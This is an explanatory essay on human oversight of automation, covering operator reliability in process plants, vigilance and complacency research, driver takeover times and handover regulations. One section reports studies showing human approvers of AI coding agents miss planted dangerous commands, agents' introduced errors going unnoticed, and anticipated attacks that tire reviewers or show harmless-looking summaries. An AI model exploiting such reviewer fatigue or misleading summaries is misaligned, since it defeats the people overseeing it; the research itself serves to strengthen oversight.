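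| Criterion | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, authority and responsibility | Analyst | She had the time, information and power to hold the payment |
| Moral responsibility, as Sterz and colleagues define it | Analyst | She could have made the call and knew why it mattered |
| Cheapest way to avoid this loss | Analyst | A $5 call would have prevented it |
| Insurance and economic benefit | Bank | It can insure against fraud, and it earns the fees |
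| Capacity to bear the loss | Bank | The sum could ruin her |

The sensible answer is to give the analyst the task, let the bank discipline her for skipping it, and have the bank bear the $400,000 unless a statute places it elsewhere. The bank then has a reason to check that analysts make the calls. If it had given her only 30 seconds per payment, she would have been unable to follow the rule, and there would be little case for disciplining her.

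### Putting a number on a human action

These criteria don't measure how much safety a designer can expect from a person. Engineers in process plants estimate this with layer of protection analysis. For a given accident scenario, they estimate how often the initiating event happens and list the protection layers that could each stop the accident independently. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The engineers multiply the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities to get the expected frequency of the accident, which the company compares with the frequency it will tolerate.

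Suppose a control valve sticks once in ten years, and pressure in a vessel starts to rise. When an alarm sounds, an operator has to shut off the feed, and she fails to do so one time in ten. An automatic relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the operator really fails half the time, the rate is five times higher.

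| Assumption about the operator | Her probability of failure | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual credit | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| The initiating fault also silences the alarm in 30 percent of cases | 0.37 | 0.00037 | about 2,700 years |
| She fails half the time | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| No credit at all | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The 0.37 is the 30 percent of cases in which she hears nothing plus a tenth of the remaining 70 percent. A company that tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years would approve the design if it used the usual figure and reject it if it used any of the others.

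That usual figure, 0.1, is the most credit analysts normally give an operator's response to an alarm. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade guide from Petro Solutions, allows it only if the alarm is independent of the initiating cause, so the two must not share a transmitter, communication network or input card. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, similarly limits the credit for an ordinary control system, which carries many of the alarms, to a tenfold reduction in risk.

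The 0.1 probability of failure covers the equipment as well as the person. If the alarm fails 3 times in 100, the operator can fail only about 7 times in 100 before the layer exceeds 0.1. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists the operator's training and time to respond among the other factors that determine this probability. It also requires every layer to be specific to the hazard, auditable, independent and dependable.

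Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, adds that the person must be physically able to take the action and have time for it. It also notes that operators are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict the state of the rest of the process. An analyst who pictures an idle operator waiting for one alarm will therefore give the operator too much credit.

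In a worked example from Process Improvement Institute (2026), the analysts apply these tests strictly. A plant feeds liquid from storage spheres to a vaporizer, and an operator has to switch spheres before one runs low. The initiating event is his failure to switch in time. The analysts don't count the ordinary level indicator and its alarm as protection, because he was already relying on that indicator when he made the mistake. They do count a second alarm, which uses the safety system's separate level sensors and leaves him more than 60 minutes to switch. But they call it only a "possible" layer of protection, because it works only if he acts quickly enough, and they recommend a written guide to the response.

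An hour is ample time for a person to respond to an alarm, but a few minutes may be too little. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. By these standards, the Tempe driver's response to an alarm would have earned no credit, because the alert came far too late.

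The calculation also bears on blame. A designer who enters 0.1 has accepted in writing that a trained operator will fail one time in ten. When an operator does fail, the company can hardly treat it as an unforeseeable personal lapse. The valve in this example sticks once in ten years, so an operator may face the alarm only a few times in her career. With alarms this rare, the plant would need to run deliberate trials to find out whether 0.1 was right, because its records alone will not show it.

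### Dividing work between people and machines

The oldest method of dividing tasks between humans and machines is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. According to the list, humans are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. The designer gives each task to whichever is better at it.

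Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the later research in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They consider the list a useful baseline, but not a systematic way to divide the functions of a complex plant. Machines now match or exceed people at some of the tasks the list assigns to people. Many tasks are also shared, as when a computer gathers and evaluates information for a procedure that an operator still oversees.

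Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error and automation, argued in 2002 that a designer cannot replace a person with a machine at one task and expect the rest of the work to stay the same. The change creates new tasks and new ways to fail, so the designer has to work out how the person and the machine will cooperate.

Uber's removal of the second crew member shows how reassigning one task can change the rest of a job. On paper, only the logging moved to a tablet, but the second person had apparently also been keeping the driver attentive, a task that nobody had listed. The tablet also gave the driver a new reason to look down. Designers still have to assign duties, but such effects are a further reason to analyse the whole job again after each change.

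A function may also need neither a person nor an active machine. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of reactors in which the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, which prevents a runaway and gives operators time. Other designs cool the reactor by natural circulation. People can still defeat these passive systems, for instance by leaving a bypass valve in the wrong position after maintenance, so the designs move some of the human risk from the control room to the maintenance crew.

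### Choosing what to do with each duty

A designer who has applied these criteria has five options for each duty.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the duty | The person already has the time, information, control and protection to carry it | The technician decides whether to enter the robot cell |
| Assign it with changes | A specific gap stands in the way, and the designer can close it | She isolates the cell after the designers add an air gauge and a valve that locks |
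| Automate it | The response must be faster or steadier than a person can manage, and a machine can do it reliably | Software blocks a trade above a fixed limit |
| Add a technical layer | A person can help, but the consequences of a missed response are too serious | A relief valve backs up the operator |
| Do not operate | No available combination of people and equipment makes the risk acceptable | A process can fail in seconds, and no automatic response is reliable enough |

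Safety engineers usually consider such options in order of effectiveness. Johnsen and Park use a hierarchy of controls that starts with eliminating the hazard, then moves to substituting another approach, engineering controls such as better alarms and displays, procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Assigning a duty to someone and training them for it comes near the bottom. It is often the cheapest option to introduce, which may be why designers choose it first.

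Automating a duty can create new ones. If software blocks oversized trades, someone has to set the limit, keep it up to date and notice when the software stops enforcing it. Each of these duties needs its own decision about whether a person should carry the risk.

A company can refuse to operate a system under certain conditions without abandoning it entirely. An operator of driverless cars can keep them off certain roads, or off all roads in heavy rain, and a plant can run at lower pressure while a safety valve is out for repair. Uber similarly capped its cars' speed after the crash, which gave both the software and the people in the car more time to respond.

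## What people can do when their job is to watch

A person can have enough time, information and control to perform a duty and still miss the moment when they need to act. How often this happens depends largely on how rare such moments are and what else the person is doing.

### Rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay searched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline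 was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited is therefore a fair summary of the laboratory work but a poor rule for a control room. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. The share of signals people detect overall matters at least as much as the decline. It drops when signals are faint, brief, irregular or rare, and good automation makes them rarer.

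A watcher can start missing more signals without getting worse at telling them from the background. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence she wants before she reports a signal. The National Academies review found that in many experiments sensitivity held steady while people became more cautious about reporting, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly when signals are hard to distinguish, arrive quickly or have to be compared with something in memory.

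For a watcher who wants to minimise expected costs, the theory gives an exact threshold. She should raise the alarm when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real signal as from the background, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of cases that are real. Suppose a bank analyst's evidence separates fraudulent payments from honest ones by three standard deviations, which is good discrimination.

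| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Cost of a miss | Threshold β | Frauds she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Same as a false alarm | 9 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Same as a false alarm | 999 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times a false alarm | 10 | 77% |

Her ability is the same in all three rows. Managers who scold her for every delayed payment push her towards the second row, regardless of the bank's fraud policy. The percentages are only illustrative, since people don't calculate β while they work, but they suggest that some "inattention" is a reasonable response to how the employer has set up the job.

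### Machines that are nearly always right

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, the people tested in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to help them, but it sometimes failed. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some of them the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures.

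However, when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness, since people attended to the tasks that visibly required it. Designers should therefore be wary of giving overseers other work during quiet periods, as Uber did with its logging tablet.

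Even someone who notices a failure may not know what to do about it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, then made the system fail. After the failure, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. People lost less situation awareness when they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

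A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch, bears on how general this is. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call its result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. DOA is the degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more stages of a task or does more within each stage.

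The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after the automation broke down. Situation awareness (−0.29) and self-reported workload (−0.24) also tended to fall as automation increased, though results for both conflicted between experiments.

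The trade-off was much steeper in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a failure. If this is right, a designer who expects an overseer to take over should let the machine diagnose the problem but leave at least part of the choice of action to the person. For example, a grid dispatcher might see a ranked list of overloaded lines and decide which one to relieve.

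I would put more weight on the direction of these figures than on their size.

 

The ranks reflect only whether a difference was statistically significant. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested people after a breakdown, and all but four used students as participants.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the model predicted.

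Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a plant valve that did not close. The procedure system itself kept working, so the crews never had to cope with the loss of their automation.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, and did not ask what the readings were.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning discounted this.
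- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and still concluded that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. In an earlier reply to another researcher, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that laboratory results therefore cannot predict performance in a real plant.

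Given the objection about the valve, the experiment seems to provide little evidence about what happens when the automation fails. It still suggests that a working procedure system need not make crews worse at handling a fault in the plant, which is more common. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included few real operators, and they regard the effect's strength in real workplaces as an open question. A plant designer should therefore not use the meta-analysis to predict error rates, and should test crews on failures of both the automation and the plant.

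### Skills without practice

Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade, and some of the clearest recent evidence of this comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months on either side.

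Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review similar findings in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They add that newcomers who start out with an agent may never acquire those abilities, a problem Bainbridge's once-expert operators did not have. Much of their evidence concerns people using AI for writing or analysis, so it applies only indirectly to dispatchers or plant operators.

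The philosopher Gareth Evans-Jones warns in Atlantico's *Les «conducteurs de sécurité» à bord des robotaxis Uber* (2026) that robotaxi safety drivers who only observe may also lose their driving skills. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. A safety driver who drives her own car every day is in a better position to keep her skills than an operator whose plant almost never needs manual control.

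### Approving what an AI agent does

Recent data on the approver's job come from coding agents, which write and run software commands. Many of them pause to ask the user for permission. The AI company Anthropic makes one such agent, Claude Code. Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

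Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

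The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those. A company that used both would have let 110 through instead of 116, so the person would have added almost nothing as a second protection layer. In process-plant engineering terms, these approvers had a probability of failure on demand of about 0.86, far above the 0.1 that analysts usually assume for an operator.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was announcing that the classifier would replace most permission requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic's usage data are nevertheless consistent with the result. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show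 carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do to the user's files.

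Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget and finds that safety peaks when she is asked about only some actions. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows why. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter selects 50 that include eight of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer sees only those 50 and catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions, she stops about 1.4 a day. If she sees all 500 in random order and her catch rate drops to 5 percent after the first 50, she stops about 0.6 a day.

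People may also feel vigilant when they are not. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily spotted an error when a test visibly failed, but when the flawed code passed the available checks, they often missed the error and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the error and misread it. An overseer's report that she was paying attention is therefore weak evidence that she was.

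These experiments involved code, and approving payments differs in ways that could make errors easier or harder to catch. A bank analyst reviewing a payment flagged by fraud software already has a reason to be suspicious, and she may lose her job over a mistake. But someone may be trying to deceive her. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster who controls an AI payment agent could send dozens of genuine small invoices before the false one. Until someone runs a trial like Anthropic's on payments, a bank would be unwise to assume that its approvers do much better than the testers did.

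The Singapore Consensus also describes an alternative in Amazon's agent platform. Some actions need only the user's confirmation, but for others the agent hands control back so the user can change the details or add information. A treasurer who has to enter the payee's account number from her own records is doing part of the work, and she can notice a mismatch that she might have missed if she only had to click to confirm.

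### Keeping drivers attentive

Drivers of partly automated cars must monitor the automation without a control-room operator's training or supervision. Studies of how they behave have produced conflicting results, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct the meta-analysis in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*. Some studies had found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, but the findings on this also conflicted.

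Carmakers check drivers' attention in two main ways. A torque sensor detects small forces on the steering wheel, which suggest that a hand is on it, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking. A camera can follow the driver's eyes or head, though a driver may look at the road while thinking about something else. If either system detects inattention, the car warns the driver, makes the warning more insistent if the driver doesn't respond, and may eventually lock the driver out of the automation temporarily.

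UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024 by the UN's forum for vehicle rules, makes this sequence compulsory for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The car must check both the driver's hands and whether the driver is looking at something relevant to driving, so a torque sensor alone is not enough. It must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and escalate its warnings if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver still does nothing, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and stop. It must also disable the system for the rest of the trip if the driver is repeatedly inattentive. Regulators have since worked on amendments for hands-free motorway driving, where the driver's gaze becomes the main evidence of attention.

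At Tempe, a five-second limit would have warned Vasquez only about one second before impact. It would have helped more if the system had locked her out for her long looks down earlier in the trip, which would have ended the test drive before the car reached Herzberg.

Regulators and researchers know less about whether such measures prevent crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing at least 20 crashes in cars that had received it. It also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that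 drivers could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes are a reason to investigate, but the count alone doesn't show the update's effect. Measuring that effect would require the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, adjusted for the kinds of road. A 2025 Florida verdict held Tesla partly liable for an earlier death involving Autopilot, but it doesn't show whether the new warnings work.

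In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on design features, so a better rating does not prove that a system has fewer crashes.

Later that year IIHS published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly half of them while at least one hand was on the wheel. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel. Warnings escalated less often as the drivers gained experience, which could mean they were paying more attention or had learned how to stop the warnings. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

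### Breaks, planted events and manual practice

Employers can schedule and test their staff, which a carmaker can't do with drivers. Mitchell and colleagues propose many such measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, deliberately planted errors and regular work without AI, but they did not test them.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that breaks help. Mackworth found that an interruption, such as a telephone call in the middle of the watch, restored performance. Rotation should help for the same reason, but each change of shift brings in someone who has not been following the process. That is why the operators Bainbridge described used to arrive early.

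Planted events have a stronger theoretical case because they make signals less rare. If the bank in the earlier example added enough fake frauds to raise the share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, its analyst would in theory catch 58 percent of frauds instead of 21 percent, assuming false alarms and misses are still considered equally bad. The National Academies review also cites experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals continued to do better when signals became rare. Both results depend on the fakes resembling real events, because analysts who learn to recognise the fakes will go on missing real frauds.

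A planted event must also be harmless if the person fails to act. Anthropic's researchers changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the command had no effect. A power company can do the same in a simulator, but it should not create a false overload on a live control screen, because a dispatcher might respond by cutting off real customers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers may use such records for performance reviews, which would give staff a reason to game them.

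| Remedy | What researchers have measured | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-torque warnings | Drivers respond within seconds | That they then watch the road |
| Camera monitoring and lockouts | Cameras can detect long glances away | How many crashes they prevent |
| Fewer, larger approvals | Users reject plans far more often than single commands | That they reject the right ones |
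| Automatic check in place of routine approvals | It blocked 89% of planted commands; people blocked 13.6% | That this holds outside coding |
| Breaks and rotation | Interruptions restore detection in the laboratory | The best schedule for a real control room |
| Planted events | More frequent signals improve detection in the laboratory | That the gain carries over to real failures |
| Manual practice | Unaided performance fell after doctors began using AI | How much practice prevents the loss |

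Manual practice is the hardest of these to schedule, because the automation usually does the routine job better and every practice session gives up some of that benefit. It makes sense to start with tasks the person may have to perform without warning, and to use a simulator when a mistake on the real system would be dangerous. A plant that cannot provide either kind of practice should not count on the operator to take over by hand.

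## Handing control back to a person in time

Even an alert overseer with current skills needs time to take over. Before building the system, a designer can estimate how much time the overseer will have and how much she will need.

The time budget for a handover runs from the warning to the harm that will follow if nobody acts. The person has to notice the warning, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it, and the machine then takes time to respond. Whatever remains is the margin:

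margin = time from warning to harm − (detection + understanding + decision + action + system response)

Suppose the pressure in a vessel will reach its limit 12 minutes after an alarm sounds. The operator takes one minute to pick out the alarm, five to find the cause, one to decide what to do, and two to reach a valve and close it. The pressure then keeps rising for another two minutes. That takes 11 minutes in total and leaves one to spare. A designer would overestimate this margin at three minutes by leaving out the final lag, or at six by assuming that the operator would recognise the cause at once.

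If the median person needs more time to take control than the system allows, a person cannot be the fallback. Allowing slightly more time than the median is not enough either, because half of all people are slower than that.

### Events too fast for anyone

People need roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light they are expecting comes on, even though they have nothing to understand or decide. Trading software can react to a price within microseconds. If a faulty program sent a wrong order every ten microseconds, it would send 25,000 before a trader could press a stop button.

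| Sector | Event too fast for a person | Typical time before harm | Slower event that a person may be able to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | A faulty program sends wrong orders | Microseconds to milliseconds | Losses that build up over an hour |
| Power grid | Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second | A slightly overloaded line that heats up over many minutes |
| Driving | The car ahead brakes hard while the driver is reading | One to three seconds | A motorway exit that the car knows about from its map |
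| Process plant | The last stage of a runaway reaction | Seconds or less | A level or pressure that drifts for ten minutes or more |

Software or equipment has to respond first to everything in the second column. People can still help before and after the event. A risk officer sets the limits that block a trade, and a grid dispatcher reroutes power after automatic switches have cut off the faulty line. Payments can also be too fast for a person to approve. EU rules require an instant payment to arrive within ten seconds, so a bank that wants an analyst to examine one would usually have to reject it first.

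Johnsen and Park reported that people can need ten minutes to respond correctly in a crisis, and many plant upsets allow that much time. Driving is harder because a few seconds is enough for some people but not others. Researchers also have the most evidence about driving.

### How long drivers take

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a video while the car drives itself, as at Level 3. The researchers then time the participant's response to a handover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It measures response time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Getting hands back on the wheel is largely a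 reflex and takes about the same time in different situations, so it is a poor indicator of whether the driver is ready.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that the drivers' times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the full distribution of times. An average is of little use to a designer who worries mainly about the slowest drivers. But a driver who took 25 seconds might have been able to respond much sooner, since nothing gave her a reason to hurry.

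*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) offers the broadest comparison, analysing mean takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

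Drivers also responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Ordinary owners may go weeks without a request, so experiments with repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long owners need to respond.

In the meta-analysis, the mean and spread of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to produce a longer tail of slow takeovers. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it used mean times, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also noted that it covered how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

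### Driving well after taking over

Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very little time to take over respond quickly but drive poorly, partly because they overreact. More time makes their driving steadier up to a point, after which extra time brings little benefit and drivers may treat the takeover request as a false alarm.

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads, using 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They excluded cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of those 2,031 cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached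 its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

The drivers didn't necessarily make matters worse, because many took over while a conflict was still developing and the gap would probably have kept shrinking for a moment whoever was driving. The finding matters for the time budget because the danger can peak after the driver takes control. These drivers were responsible for watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the automation disengaged. A Level 3 driver who looks up from a film will probably need longer to bring the car under control.

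The evidence is mixed on whether drivers who understand the situation better also drive better. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes studies in which greater situation awareness did not reliably improve braking, steering or the distance from other vehicles. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more. What drivers do before a takeover is also more complicated than most experiments allow. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* let drivers choose their own activities and found that how they switched between activities helped predict how well they took over.

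Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use. A driver who brakes violently may score well by keeping a long time to collision, but frighten her passengers.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The buffer starts at the driver's first input and has to cover the manoeuvre, the car's response and any margin. In the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, so most of the budget was for what happens after the first input. One experiment tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit its researchers had set.

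### How many drivers would be late

A worked example shows what a long tail means for a designer. Assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The share of drivers who have not taken control after *t* seconds is then

1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 3) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For 7 seconds, ln(7/3) is 0.85, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.69. About 4.5 percent of a normal distribution lies above that value.

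The third column below shows the same calculation for drivers with a median of 5 seconds, who might be more absorbed in what they were doing. The last column is for drivers with the 3-second median who also need a 4-second buffer before the car reaches the danger.

| Time budget | Not in control by the end, median 3 s | Not in control by the end, median 5 s | Buffer under 4 s, median 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
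| 4 seconds | 28% | 67% | 100% |
| 7 seconds | 4.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Researchers have often used a time budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers. In the first case, half the drivers would be rushed at the end of it, with less than 4 seconds left to steer or brake. A designer who looked only at the mean takeover time, 3.4 seconds, might still think the budget generous.

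If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a month, a 0.8 percent failure rate would mean that 8,000 times a month the driver was not in control after 10 seconds. The formula also assumes that every driver eventually responds, but a driver who has fainted will not. Level 3 cars therefore need a reliable way to cope without the driver, and a large fleet will use it regularly.

### A handover request, step by step

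The best-known rule on asking a driver to take back control is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), it gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to visual and audible warnings, after which the car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre. In Britain, section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets five requirements for a "transition demand", and the government must write rules to ensure these are met as far as is reasonably practicable.

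In a hypothetical case, a Level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a British motorway while its driver watches a film on the built-in screen. The law allows this as long as she stays awake, in her seat and able to take over. The car then detects heavy rain ahead, in which it is not permitted to drive itself.

The car first issues the demand. Under the Act, anyone who might legally be in the driving seat must be able to perceive it, with particular regard to people with disabilities. A deaf driver would not hear a chime, and a light alone would be a poor choice for anyone, given Zhang and colleagues' findings on visual requests. The review that led to the Act, by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, also listed a clear signal to more than one sense among its requirements. The film switches off automatically.

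Second, the transition period that follows must be long enough for the driver to prepare to take control and then take it. Third, the car must keep driving itself safely and legally throughout that period. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed this third requirement because it suppressed braking for one second.

If the driver takes control, the handover is complete. If she does nothing, the fourth requirement applies, and the car must give a second signal when the period ends. This signal matters legally as well as practically because her immunity for how the car drives generally ends at that point.

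The fifth requirement is that the car stay safe if she does not respond. Under Regulation 157, it does this with the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 306 metres in 10 seconds, then needs another 117 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared. To stop before the rain, it would therefore have to issue the demand more than 420 metres away, unless it slowed down in the meantime.

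Handing control back to the driver in time is feasible for a motorway exit or a known stretch of roadworks, and often for weather. It isn't feasible if a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, because the driver has little more than 3 seconds. The car has to handle such an emergency itself, and a designer who counts the driver as a safeguard against it has miscalculated the time available.

Where the car stops also matters. Under draft guidance to newer UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the car should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Stopping in a fast lane at night protects the occupants from one danger but exposes them to another, so "reached a safe state" is not a sufficient description in a safety assessment.

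### Whether the law should fix a number

The British Act leaves the length of the transition period to later rules. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport asked the public whether to set a value, as Regulation 157 does, what the minimum should be, and whether different situations or drivers need different treatment. It also asked whether all makes of car should present the demand in the same way. The department called the 10-second rule a "de facto international benchmark".

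The UN has meanwhile moved towards letting manufacturers choose the transition period. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The Department for Transport had described the draft as setting no minimum transition period but requiring manufacturers to justify their choice in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the May 2026 amendments to the draft, which were mostly corrections and did not add a minimum.

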